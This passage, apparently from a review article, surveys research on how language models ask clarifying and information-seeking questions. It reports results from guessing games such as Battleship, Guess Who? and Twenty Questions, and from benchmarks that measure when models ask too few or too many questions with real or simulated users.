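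Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity were close to chance at predicting whether a model knew two or more correct answers. Earlier work had found that they detected world ambiguity well, so a method's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at the other.

Tang and colleagues suggest that a model should decline to answer if it knows no correct answer, answer if it knows one, and ask for clarification if it knows several. This rule reflects what the model can do with the user's reply, but it can serve the user badly. A model that knows only the 2016 cast would treat the question as clear and answer "Scarlett Johansson", even to someone who meant the 1967 film. A model that knows there are two films but not who voiced the snake in either would decline, although asking "Which film?" would be useful if it could look up the cast. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their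 measure leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer.

Their count also ignores how likely each reading is, so a model that knows about Boston, Georgia, would have to ask which Boston the user meant.

### Choosing the beliefs

An ideal observer is the best standard for comparing askers when the possibilities and rules are known, as on a Battleship board, because it gives every asker the same credit for the same information. The asking model's own beliefs are better suited to choosing its next question or explaining why it chose the last one. They are a poor basis for ranking models, since each model's mistaken beliefs would affect its own score. A second model can score open conversations, including those of people, whose beliefs a program can't read. But the same model should score every asker, and researchers should first test it on games where they can calculate the right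 score.

Scoring a question against both the ideal observer's beliefs and the asking model's own can show what went wrong. For example, the untrained Llama 2 asked whether the target was a mammal after learning that it wasn't a bird. This question scores 0 bits under the ideal observer's beliefs. If it scores 1 bit under the model's own beliefs, the model didn't use the previous answer and needs to get better at keeping track of answers. If it also scores 0 bits under the model's own beliefs, those beliefs already determined the answer, and the model needs to get better at choosing questions.

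## Do better questions lead to better results?

A more informative question improves the result only if the answerer replies correctly and the asker uses the reply well. Information gain and success often go together. In Hutson and colleagues' guessing game, for example, games with a higher average gain were shorter. But this could be because some models are better at everything. To measure the effect of the questions, researchers have to improve them and leave the rest of the model unchanged, as Grand and colleagues did with Battleship in October 2025.

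### Captain and Spotter

Their version, *Collaborative Battleship*, has two players on the same team. Four ships, each two to five tiles long, are hidden on a grid of 64 tiles. The Captain starts with a blank board and can either fire at a tile or ask a question. The Spotter sees all the ships but can only answer yes or no. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and asking a question doesn't use up a shot. In the 2018 study by Rothe and colleagues, people wrote one question about each partly uncovered board, but a Captain plays a whole game, so the quality of the questions can affect the result.

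Twenty-one pairs of people played a total of 126 games, swapping roles between games. They earned 20 cents for each hit and lost 10 for each miss. Pairs that asked more questions found the ships more efficiently (a correlation of 0.68), although they may also have taken more care over their shots.

To score a question, a language model turns it into a short program, as Rothe and colleagues did by hand. There are about a billion possible boards, so a computer runs the program on a sample of those that fit what the Captain has uncovered. Boards that also fit the Spotter's earlier answers get more weight. The weighted share of "yes" results is the probability used to calculate expected information gain (EIG). Grand and colleagues assume one answer in ten is wrong, which limits EIG to 0.531 bits.

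They measure results with a targeting score, which combines the share of shots that hit (precision) with the share of ship tiles found (recall):

targeting score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A player who finds every ship without missing scores 1, and a player who finds every ship but misses half the time scores 0.67.

### Better questions, better shots and better timing

Grand and colleagues added three procedures to language models, separately and together. All three use the sampled boards:

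- To choose a question, the model proposes up to ten and a program picks the one with the highest EIG.
- To choose a shot, a program picks the tile that is most likely to contain a ship.
- To choose between asking and shooting, a program compares the chance of a hit now with the average chance of a hit after the best question. It multiplies the second figure by 0.95, because that hit would come later.

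Suppose the best tile has a 40% chance of containing a ship. A "yes" to the best question would raise this to 70%. After a "no", a different tile would be best, with a 30% chance. If both answers are equally likely, the average is 50%, or 47.5% after multiplying by 0.95. This is more than 40%, so the Captain should ask.

Each model played 54 games in each setting, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The targeting scores were:

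| Procedures added | Llama 4 Scout (2025) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Questions and shots | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| All three | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

Picking the best of several questions raised Llama 4 Scout's average EIG from 0.242 to 0.469 bits and GPT-4o's from 0.296 to 0.476. It also nearly eliminated redundant questions, which fell from 18.5% to 0.2% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and from 14.6% to 1.2% of GPT-4o's. But it raised the two models' targeting scores by only 0.026 and 0.021, while better shots raised them by 0.318 and 0.277.

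Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 gathered about the same amount of information per game, but GPT-5's targeting score was nearly twice as high. Llama 4 Scout asked about 15 questions that yielded 0.242 bits each, or 3.6 bits in total. GPT-5 asked eight, which were more informative and yielded 3.8 bits in total. With the question procedure, Llama 4 Scout gathered about 7 bits per game, far more than GPT-5, but its targeting score was still only 0.393.

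Grand and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't turn information into accurate shots. Llama 4 Scout's problem went beyond the Spotter's answers, because the shot procedure scored 0.614 on its own without asking anything. It used only the hits and misses on the board, which Llama 4 Scout could also see. Starting from that result, we can divide the improvement from all three procedures into four parts:

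| Source of the improvement | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Good shots without any questions | 0.247 | 0.164 |
| The model's own questions | 0.071 | 0.113 |
| Better questions | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Better timing | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Total | 0.397 | 0.332 |

Better questions helped Llama 4 Scout about twice as much when a program chose the shots (0.056 instead of 0.026), which supports the explanation. For GPT-4o, the benefit hardly changed (0.026 instead of 0.021). With only 54 games per setting, differences this small could be due to chance. The benefit is probably also small because EIG measures information about the whole board, while the next shot depends on only a few tiles.

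GPT-5's four scores were close together. Its own questions already averaged 0.470 bits, 89% of the maximum, so the procedure had little to improve. Grand and colleagues think GPT-5 may already use similar strategies internally.

People scored 0.615, the same as the program that never asked a question, even though they had the answers to about eight questions per game. They must therefore have used their shots less well than the program did.

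With all three procedures, Llama 4 Scout did better than unaided GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons on the same board. Its 54 games cost about $1.44, compared with $144 for GPT-5's. But the procedures depend on a program that can generate possible boards, and most real tasks have no such program.

### How many questions strong players ask

Unaided GPT-5 asked 8.0 questions per game and people asked 8.2, while Llama 4 Scout asked 14.9 and GPT-4o 14.1. Weaker players, especially Llama 4 Scout, tended to use up their questions at the start of the game. People and GPT-5 also asked several early but saved some for later.

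The two highest scorers in the study, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o with all three procedures, used nearly all of their 15 questions. There was no penalty for asking questions up to the limit, so a Captain who left seven unused gave up information without gaining anything in return. The timing procedure spread the questions over the game, so later ones could address what was still uncertain after earlier shots.

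### Guess Who?

Better questions helped more in the board game Guess Who?, in which the player identifies a character by asking about traits such as hair colour and glasses. Grand and colleagues used 100 characters and allowed eight yes-or-no questions and one guess. In each setting, the models played 60 games and found the right character this often:

| Procedures added | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o |
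|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Final guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Both | 72.4% | 90.0% |

The gains from better questions alone, 11 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, could be due to chance because there were so few games. The gains from both procedures together are too large to be due to chance. Better questions also helped more when a program made the final guess, raising GPT-4o's success by 23 points instead of 11.

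Questions probably matter more here than in Battleship because they are the player's only source of information, whereas a Captain in Battleship also learns something from every shot. A player who guesses without asking anything is right 1% of the time.

### Guess My City

In January 2026, Pedrozo and colleagues published a study of a game with 40 possible cities, in which a win takes 5.32 bits. Models from 2024 and 2025 played three games for each city, with up to 30 questions per game. In some settings they could see which cities remained, and in others they saw only the conversation. The Qwen3 models also played with and without written reasoning. When the models couldn't see the remaining cities, the results were:

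| Model | Written reasoning | Bits obtained | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 4.95 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 5.32 | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 3.81 | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 5.11 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 5.21 | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on language games | no | 5.14 | 78% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B obtained 4.80 bits of information and won 77% of its games when it could see the remaining cities. When it couldn't see them, it obtained slightly more information but won 8% of its games.

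Qwen3-8B's games without the list ended 0.37 bits short on average. A game that ended with two or more cities left was at least 1 bit short, so at most about 37% of games ended that way. At least about 63% therefore ended with only one city left, but the model won just 8% of all games. So it lost more than half of its games even though its questions had ruled out every other city on the list.

The model did not have the list of 40 cities, so an answer that ruled out all but one of them could still leave it with hundreds of other possible cities. The score of 4.95 bits measures the uncertainty of an observer who has the list, so it overstates the information the model had.

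The instructions may also have contributed. They told the model to avoid questions that reveal the target, but the only way to win was to name the city, so a model that followed this advice literally could never win. This can't be the main explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of its games under the same instructions.

With written reasoning, Qwen3-8B won 94% of its games without seeing the list, so the answers to good questions were usually enough to find the city. Reasoning could have helped it keep track of the answers, ask better questions or realise that it had to make a guess, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

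Qwen3-8B also answered every question and removed the excluded cities, so its mistakes affect the measured gain. If it removes the target by mistake, the removal still counts as progress. If it fails to remove cities that an answer excludes, a good question gets a low score. Pedrozo and colleagues chose famous cities to reduce such errors and acknowledge that their results depend on this model's knowledge. The errors were probably rare when the asking model could see the list, because in five of those six settings it won every game with exactly one city left. Questions from a model that can't see the list may be harder to process.

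### Questions considered and questions chosen

Pedrozo and colleagues also compared the questions that models asked with those they had considered in their written reasoning:

| Model | Sees the list | Questions considered per turn | Chose the best one | Gain of chosen question (bits) | Gain of best question (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 9.7 | 19% | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 7.6 | 25% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
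| Qwen3-8B | yes | 5.1 | 36% | 0.66 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 5.9 | 26% | 0.77 | 1.40 |

Pedrozo and colleagues conclude that the smaller model partly makes up for its size by considering more questions when it isn't given the list. Success rates were low, but Qwen3-8B chose the best question nearly twice as often as a model picking at random from 9.7 questions, which would choose it about 10% of the time.

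The last column exaggerates how much the models missed, because it includes lucky guesses. The question procedure in Battleship avoids this problem by ranking the candidates before anyone knows the answer. It still nearly doubled Llama 4 Scout's average gain, which is better evidence that models often fail to ask the best question they can think of.

### When the answer is wrong

A good question yields little information if the answerer is unreliable. The human Spotters in Battleship answered 92.5% of questions correctly. Llama 4 Scout answered 62.2% correctly when it replied directly, and 78.4% when it reasoned first and wrote a program to work out the answer. If an answerer is as likely to mistake a yes for a no as a no for a yes, the best possible question yields 0.62 bits from a human Spotter, 0.25 bits from Llama 4 Scout when it reasons and writes a program, and only 0.04 bits when it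 replies directly.

Some questions are harder to answer because they are vague or depend on what happened earlier in the game. For example, "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" makes sense only to someone who remembers which ship the players were discussing. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.8% on simple questions and 60.4% on these, while people's accuracy was nearly the same on both.

People misunderstand each other too. One Captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6", heard "yes" and missed with a series of shots in that area. The Captain used the next question to accuse the Spotter of lying. The Spotter later explained that a ship on A2 also counted as being before C6.

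Wrong answers still cost the models of 2026 many games. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, published in September 2026, six models each played 68 games in both roles, as the asker who has to identify a document and as the answerer who can read it. Three of the six models then served as judges and checked the answers in every lost game. According to one of the judges, the causes were:

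| Model | Games lost | Wrong answer | Questions didn't separate the target from the final guess | Guess contradicted the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| The other five models together | 84 | 30 | 52 | 2 |

The other judges gave similar totals, although two of the three found fewer errors in their own answers than the others did. Claude Opus 5 lost mostly because it said "no" when the answer was yes, often about something in the document's first sentence. For example, it denied that the subject of an article about an American actress was a woman.

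The asker can't detect a wrong answer, so it removes the target and uses its remaining questions to divide documents that are all wrong. If 2% to 3% of answers are wrong, between 18% and 26% of ten-question games contain at least one error, which can spoil a game even when the questions are perfect.

These wrong answers also complicate the paper's main evidence that better questions lead to more wins. Across the six models, the estimated information per opening question had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of games won. But the estimate is based on how often the answer was "yes", so Claude Opus 5's false "no" answers lowered both its estimate and its number of wins. Among the other five models, whose estimates were all between 0.93 and 1.00 bits, the correlation is about zero.

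Only three of the 124 lost games ended with a guess that contradicted correct answers. Current models therefore seem good at checking a final guess against the evidence, at least in this game. They may still lose track of the remaining documents earlier, which would likely lead them to ask questions that fail to separate the target from the others. This mistake would appear in the table as a problem with the questions.

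### When the asker doesn't use the answers

Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished dialogue to isolate how well the models used the answers, and some identified the target more reliably than others. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) changed the questions and the use of answers separately. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to imitate a program that calculates what each answer implies.

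In one task, the model asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 films the user hasn't seen. Li, Chang and Garcia varied how the program chose its questions. They also varied whether the model learned only to copy its questions and recommendations or also to write down its beliefs about the user's taste. The trained models recommended the user's favourite film this often:

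| What the model learned to write | Program asked at random | Program asked the question with the highest EIG |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and recommendations | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Beliefs as well | 17.6% | 34.5% |

Learning from better questions didn't help the models that wrote no beliefs, but it nearly doubled the success of those that did.

A further test confirmed that the first group had trouble using the answers. When Li, Chang and Garcia gave a model from this group the program's own questions and the answers to them, its success hardly changed. When they instead kept the model's questions and calculated the best recommendation from the answers, success rose much of the way to the program's level. The model had gathered useful information but couldn't work out which film to recommend.

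The gap was even clearer in a word-guessing game with 40 possible words. Models that wrote no beliefs usually had enough information to identify the word within three attempts. But the model that had learned from the best questions needed 19.2 attempts on average, because it repeated guesses and lost track of what it had ruled out. With written beliefs, the same model needed an average of 3.4 attempts.

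In a third task, the model had to work out the 24 outputs of three hidden circuits and could ask for 18 of them, which left little to infer. It succeeded 92.0% of the time without written beliefs and 92.7% with them.

Li, Chang and Garcia trained each version only once, and the skills didn't carry over to a new kind of task. Their results show that writing down beliefs can close the gap, but not that it would help every model.

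### When the asker doesn't get the information

Some current models have the opposite problem. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a simulated employee knew facts that the written records lacked. Each plan received a loss between 0, for the best possible plan, and 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. These are the average losses from November 2026:

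| Model | Questions asked | Told every fact | Had to ask | After up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

All four models planned much better when they had the facts, so their main difficulty was getting them. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of the tasks when it had to ask for the facts.

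The three models that asked questions regularly were only slightly better at finding facts that mattered than similar facts that didn't. Many facts that changed the best plan had a "twin", a similar fact that made no difference. In one task, the return time of one vehicle changed the best route, while the return time of another didn't. Before their first plan, the three models learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. Asking more questions didn't solve this. On most of the larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and still learned only 37% of the important facts.

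Much of this disappears in the final plans. If the employee rejected a plan, the model could revise it up to twice, and the rejection often revealed what was wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions and still reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. The other three models started with quite different losses and ended with almost equal ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues therefore judge how well a model asks questions by its first plan, which it makes before any feedback.

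## Do scores from guessing games carry over to clarifying real requests?

No published study appears to have tested whether the models that do best at guessing games are also best at clarifying real users' requests. There are good reasons to doubt that they are. In Twenty Questions, the player has to ask questions, can ask up to a fixed number without penalty, and is asking someone who knows the answer. Often somebody has also listed the possible targets. An assistant that books a dinner has to decide whether to ask at all and think of the possibilities itself. The user may not know yet how many guests are coming, and every question takes up the user's time.

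### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions. Human annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the film versions of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each one was ambiguous.

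On average, the models recognised 62% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when they had to answer, even the models that asked most often asked the user a clarifying question in only about 5% of these cases. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% and made them ask even less often.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The first claim is doubtful, because at least three of the models also called more than 60% of the clear questions ambiguous. Calling most questions ambiguous, whether or not they are, shows little ability to recognise ambiguity. The second claim depends on the instructions, which told the models to answer directly.

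Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly affect how often a model asks for clarification. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score. The average over all models was 24.2%. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while the newest ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Su and Cardie tested older models, so their 5% is a poor estimate for current ones. However, even GPT-6 Astra usually went ahead without asking in *PersonaCUABench*, so under-asking has not disappeared.

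*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that use software tools ask about the right requests, which a count of questions can't show. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, that makes it wrong to go ahead, so the agent should ask for clarification or refuse. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always asks scores zero. An agent that chooses at random, carrying out each task with probability p, gets both right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

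The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 were below 50%. Some agents noticed the problem too late, for example by cancelling a flight before seeing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The score doesn't separate asking from refusing, so it measures judgement about when to stop more than skill at clarification.

### Too few questions or too many?

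In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on longer conversations and concluded that models ask too few questions, and that this gets worse as a conversation goes on. They combined 1,020 ambiguous requests with six types of simulated user to make 6,120 scripted dialogues. At each turn, the model had to either answer or ask a clarifying question.

Results from the first turn support their conclusion. Every request was ambiguous, so the models should always have asked a question, but on average they answered instead 23% of the time.

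At the second turn, the user has replied to a clarifying question. If the reply is precise, or if the user refuses to say more, the model should now answer. If the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong, it should ask again. Most of the models made the opposite mistake here:

| Model | Answered when it should have asked | Asked again after a precise reply | Asked again after a refusal |
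|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2% | 51.3% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.9% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3% | 30.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Average of all ten | 21.8% | 34.2% | 55.6% |

Eight of the ten models asked needlessly more often than they answered too soon. The exceptions were the two Qwen models.

Some of the extra questions may have been reasonable. Luo and colleagues did not list the facts each request needs. They assumed that one precise reply is enough, but an assistant given the destination, dates and budget of a trip may still need the traveller's starting point.

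The evidence that models get worse in longer conversations is weaker than it looks. The average score falls from 76.6% at the first turn to 54.0% at the second and 49.2% at the third. But a dialogue seems to count as correct at the second turn only if the first decision was also correct. If so, the scores would almost certainly fall. Each model's second-turn score is within one percentage point of its first-turn score multiplied by its share of correct second decisions. For o3, this is 71.8% × 64.2% = 46.1%, the published figure. Taken alone, 70.5% of the second decisions were correct.

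The third turn includes only the four difficult types of user, so its scores are not comparable with those from the second turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 even scored higher in the third turn, but the small Qwen model fell sharply, to 21%.

### Scoring a whole conversation by regret

A single score can count both kinds of mistake if it puts a price on questions. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, do this in a benchmark called RegretBench. Each conversation earns

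reward = success − cost − penalties.

Success is 1 if the model ends up with the meaning the user intended, and 0 otherwise. The cost term is a fixed weight times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the assistant produces. Penalties apply to questions that don't help separate the possible meanings, further questions once the meaning is clear, unhelpful replies from the user, and running out of turns without an answer. Ta and colleagues don't state the weight or the size of the penalties.

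Regret is the reward the model missed:

regret = reward of a reference policy − reward of the model.

The reference policy is a program that knows the possible meanings and which questions separate them, and plans its questions under the same costs.

Suppose that every message from the assistant costs 0.05 and that there are no penalties. A user asks, "Who are the main actors in the film Red Dust?", and two films of that name are equally likely. Another asks what Neymar is known for, and there is a 98% chance that they mean the footballer. If one question always settles the meaning, the rewards are:

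| Request | Answer at once | Ask, then answer | Regret of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Dust | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.45 for answering |
| Neymar | 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.03 for asking |

With these penalties, asking is worthwhile if the best guess has less than a 95% chance of being right, because the value of the information then exceeds the penalty for asking.

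RegretBench includes the question about Red Dust but not the one about Neymar, because Ta and colleagues removed requests with one dominant meaning. They treat the meanings of each remaining request as equally likely, so nearly every request calls for at least one question. The benchmark can detect a model that asks too many questions, but it can hardly detect one that asks about requests most people would find clear.

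Ta and colleagues also report normalised regret, which divides the regret by the amount the reference policy gains over the best immediate answer. A value of 0 means that the model did as well as the reference, and 1 means that it did no better than the best immediate guess. With a cooperative simulated user and up to five questions, the results on factual requests included:

| Model | Found the right meaning | Questions | Cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
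|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.0 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest normalised regret, closed less than half of the gap between guessing and the reference policy. Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning twice as often as K2-V2, which asked almost no questions, but its extra questions offset most of the benefit.

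### Good questions asked too often

In RegretBench, a question raises the reward only if it leads to a better answer, however clear or informative it is. Suppose the user has already said that they mean the 2004 film, and the model asks, "The one set in South Africa?" The question is accurate and easy to answer, and a judge who read it alone might rate it highly. But the model loses another 0.05 for asking it, plus a penalty for redundancy. If that penalty is 0.10, the reward falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

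Whether we rate a model's questions or measure regret could change which model looks best. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, both people and a GPT-4.1 judge gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest average rating for its clarifying questions. But it also asked again after 85.5% of refusals, and a regret score would penalize it for every question the user didn't want.

Llama 4 Scout and GPT 4.1 were equally good at finding the right meaning, but Llama 4 Scout's reward was a third lower. About half of the difference came from longer conversations and half from penalties. Its many questions did no harm in the Battleship study, where questions carried no penalty.

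The score's fairness to models that ask many questions depends on its penalty, which is based on tokens, a poor measure of a user's time. K2Think V2 asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT 4.1, but its penalty was 40 times as large. Since success adds at most 1 to the reward, K2Think V2's reward would have been negative even if it had always been right. K2-V2 asked almost no questions and still had a larger penalty than GPT 4.1, so the penalty mainly reflects how much text a model generates. Ta and colleagues also point out that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when mistakes are serious.

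*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) measures the burden on the user more directly. Its burden score depends on the number of questions and rises if a language model judges a question hard to read or not worth asking. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people's judgments of which took more effort matched the score 75% of the time. Limiting eight models to between one and three questions in customer-service tasks cut the score by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they had earned without a limit. Most of the benefit of asking must therefore come from a few questions.

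Asking more questions can make the result worse. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent's success rate in airline and retail tasks rose from about 15% without clarification to over 21% with a moderate number of questions, then levelled off or fell as it asked more. According to the paper, this happens because redundant exchanges disrupt the agent's reasoning. An ideal player of a guessing game never has this problem, because it can ignore an answer that adds nothing.

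### The same method in a game and in programming

A way of choosing questions can work in both settings even if the scores don't carry over. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* applies one method to Twenty Questions and to programming:

1. The model writes down a sample of solutions that fit everything it knows so far, such as 20 animals or several versions of a program.
2. It proposes five questions.
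3. It works out how each solution would answer each question.
4. It asks the question that splits the solutions most evenly.

In programming, a question can be a test case. Suppose someone wants a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 2], some programs would return [1, 2], while others would delete every number that occurs more than once and return [1]. Asking what the function should return for this list shows which behavior the person wants.

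In both settings, the method did better than simply prompting for a good question. The advantage was smaller for more capable models, which already asked better questions without it. In the game, the method did much worse when it used the model's own probabilities for the sampled animals instead of treating them all as equally likely.

The programming test is closer to a practical task, but it leaves out most of what makes real clarification hard. The answers came from running a correct program, so they were always available and right. A person, by contrast, may not have thought about duplicates. The test also treated every question as equally burdensome, and the model didn't have to decide whether to ask or when to stop. The paper acknowledges that both decisions matter. It also notes that examples of correct output can help a model write better code even when the request was clear, so some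 of the improvement may be unrelated to ambiguity.

*Value of Information* (2026) adds one of the missing decisions, when to stop asking. In its standard version of Twenty Questions, the model is told to use all 20 questions, but in another version it can stop when it chooses. The second version is better preparation for real requests, since a user would quickly lose patience with a model that always asked 20 questions.

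### Searching without a list

*Re-Search*, from November 2026, removes a different simplification by not giving the model a list of possible ideas. The model starts with the problem a published paper addresses and has to work out the paper's solution by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. A second model reads the paper and answers them. After every ten questions, the first model writes down its best guess, and three other models rate how much of the idea it has recovered, from 1 to 10.

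Across six models and 200 papers, the first 10 questions raised the score by 1.3 to 3.2 points and the next 20 by only 0.2 to 0.8. Three models gained almost nothing from the remaining 70 questions, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily.

The score after 30 questions had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the final score. This is weak evidence that early questions matter, because some papers are easier than others and most models hardly improved after question 30. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a model's best and worst games for each paper were cut off after 30 questions, and the same model finished each of them three more times. The better opening was still ahead at the end for 73% to 79% of the papers, and the average gap barely changed.

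Huang and colleagues found the opposite in their logic puzzles, where a wrong first question made little difference. The two results are compatible because one wasted question is easier to make up for than thirty, and a player who can see the list of available facts can choose a different one. In *Re-Search*, the player has to think of the possibilities itself, so a poor start can keep it searching in the wrong area. For example, after learning that one paper used statistics about a network's weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent dozens of questions guessing which statistic.

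The weaker models improved most when the experimenters supplied possibilities. Some games began with a survey of 20 to 42 candidate approaches. If the survey included the paper's core idea, the models usually asked about it within the first few questions, and final scores were up to 1.25 points higher than when the survey included a plausible decoy instead. Better candidate questions also helped. After 30 questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.16 on its own, 4.57 when it could choose among four of its own proposals, and 5.20 when it could choose from questions proposed by four models.

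These models, like the people in the Battleship experiments, were better at choosing a question than at thinking of one. A game that lists the possibilities makes the hardest part, thinking of a question, easier, so its scores probably overstate how well a weak model would do with an open request. But *Re-Search* doesn't test how well models clarify such requests either, because the answerer has the full paper and there is no penalty for asking 100 questions.

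### Comparing the same models

A few models appear in more than one test, and their rankings don't always carry over from one to another. In the logic puzzles with three missing facts, GPT-5-mini obtained sufficient information more than twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On RegretBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with a higher success rate (84% against 77%) and lower normalised regret (0.56 against 0.77). Two models are far too few to establish a pattern.

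Rankings can also change between two kinds of clarification. On factual requests, Grok 4.1 Fast earned a slightly higher reward than Llama 4 Maverick. When the task was to find out which product a shopper wanted, Grok 4.1 Fast's reward fell to −0.06, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.47.

Scores also depend on the type of user. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.5 Flash earned almost the same reward with cooperative users (0.565 and 0.566), but 0.490 and 0.400 with users who sometimes contradicted themselves. A guessing game with a reliable answerer would not show this difference.

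*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison by testing the same four models on Twenty Questions and on personalised assistance. But with four models, a correlation has to be above 0.95 to be statistically significant. GPT-4o also played the user and judged the results, so even a high correlation might not hold with real people.

### Simulated and real users

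Simulated users make large tests affordable, but they behave differently from people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared agents' conversations with each. The conversations were about equally long, but simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people. Simulated users were also about twice as likely to use polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you".

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic by modelling them on records of software developers working with coding agents. Some of these users make vague requests and others change their minds. Such differences affect how many questions a model asks to clarify a request. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, asked an average of 1.1 questions when Ta and colleagues' simulated users were cooperative and 2.0 when they were vague.

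A better simulated user can make training more effective. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side. Training with one simulated user had improved the assistant only marginally, while training with another had made it clearly better. Tests with people can therefore show which simulated users are worth using, even if such tests are too expensive to run for every new model.

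Another study with people, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), compared an assistant trained to clarify requests with the untrained version. Participants got results closer to what they were supposed to obtain when they used the trained assistant. It also seemed to ask fewer yes-or-no questions, which are the standard form in guessing games.

Real users can also respond to questions in ways that none of the game scores measure. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two clarifying questions. Each person then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

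People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt the assistant understood them better. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. In one task, the user had to have a smart lock fitted within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. A recommendation that matched their answer but missed the deadline might then look right.

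Zheng and colleagues prepared the questions in advance, and the recommendations took the answers into account, so the effect may come as much from the personalised recommendations as from the questions. Either way, the finding is a problem for judging clarifying questions by user satisfaction, because asking questions could raise an assistant's ratings while its users overlooked more of its mistakes.
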